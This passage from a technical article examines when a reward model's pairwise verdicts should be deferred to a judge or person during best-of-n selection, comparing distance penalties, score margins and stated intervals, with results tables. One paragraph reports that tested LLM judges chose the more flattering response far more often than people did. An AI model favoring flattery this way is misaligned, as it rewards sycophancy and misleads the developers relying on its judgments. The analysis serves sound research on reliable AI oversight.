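of the true reward of the best response in the sample. For ρ = 1, that is 71%, however many responses the developer samples. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100% as *n* grows.

These assumptions rule out both ways that distance can fail, because under them the reward model never misjudges a familiar feature and an unfamiliar feature can never make a response better.

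A distance penalty cannot detect a reward model's bias about familiar features. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality, a bias about a familiar feature such as jargon, and an error from unfamiliar features, all independent with equal variance. Ordinary best-of-n then achieves 1/√3, or 58%, of the best available quality. A penalty that completely removed the error from unfamiliar features would raise this to 1/√2, or 71%. Sampling more responses would not raise the percentage further, because the bias would remain.

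### Right scores far from the training data

The second assumption fails whenever a response is both unusual and good. A policy has to write differently from its initial version to write better, so a penalty for unfamiliar responses discourages improvement.

A reward model may correctly score a response that is far from its training data, because distance counts every difference, including those that affect neither the true reward nor the model's score. In LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment, for example, translating only the prompts barely reduced accuracy. If a rule had deferred every pair with a foreign-language prompt, about 70% of the deferred verdicts would have been correct.

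*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found a similar mismatch in the medical neural networks it tested. Feature-based detectors were better than confidence-based ones at finding unfamiliar inputs but worse at finding wrong predictions. Filtering inputs with the feature-based detectors could even lower accuracy. The paper suggests combining the two kinds of signal.

### Deferring where a better choice is worth most

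Wrong verdicts don't all cost the same. If two responses are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. The expected gain from deferring a choice is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{average loss when wrong},$$

and a good deferral signal has to predict this product.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares several signals for deciding when to override a judge that chooses among four responses. Each signal was used to select a quarter of 500 prompts, and on those prompts the response with the highest stored reference score replaced the judge's choice.

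| How the rule picked prompts | Average quality of chosen responses | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin between the judge's top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest interval stated by the judge | 0.808 | 26% |
| With perfect knowledge of the gains | 0.836 | 100% |

Routing by margin was barely better than chance. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and its top two scores tied on 99% of the prompts, so the margin could hardly rank the prompts. Some large margins also occurred on difficult prompts where the judge was wrong, and those mistakes were serious.

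The better rule required the judge to state a 95% interval with each score. These intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so their nominal coverage is unreliable. But wider intervals were associated with more frequent and more serious mistakes, which made them useful for routing. Asking for five scores per response and measuring their spread worked about as well but took more compute.

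Correct coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an interval to help with deferral. Plain split conformal prediction, for example, can have correct coverage, but its intervals all have the same width, so they don't help decide which outputs to defer.

Landesberg did not test distance from the training data, but it would have the same problem as the margin. An unfamiliar prompt may have four equally good responses, and deferring on it would then gain nothing.

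### Errors by whoever receives the output

In Landesberg's experiment, the reference scores decided the deferred choices, so those choices were correct by definition. A real judge would make some mistakes. When Landesberg had five judges choose among four responses, they achieved between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Deferring to any of them would have produced a smaller gain than the table shows.

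The judge's performance also depends on how the developer asks it to evaluate responses. In a test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. With four responses and a smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, comparing every pair instead of rating each response lowered that share from 26% to 12%.

If a rule defers a share *s* of pairs, overall accuracy changes by

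$$s \times (a_{\text{recipient}} - a_{\text{reward model}}),$$

where both accuracies refer to the deferred pairs only. A judge that is right on 90% of all pairs may be right on just 55% of the deferred ones. If the reward model is right on 60% of those, deferring a fifth of all pairs lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point.

Deferring to a judge may not correct an error if the judge shares the reward model's biases. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer judges may do better, but a developer who defers suspiciously flattering responses to a judge should first check whether the judge also favors flattery.

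The people who receive deferred comparisons also have biases, some of which the reward model learned from human labels. If raters are divided on a pair, asking one more person cannot settle it.

A guarantee on accepted outputs does not limit errors on the deferred ones. If a rule defers 20% of pairs and the person or model that receives them gets a quarter wrong, 5% of all final verdicts are wrong even if every accepted verdict is right. To estimate the error rate of the whole system, the developer also has to check the recipient's work, for instance by asking a panel to judge a random sample of the deferred pairs again.
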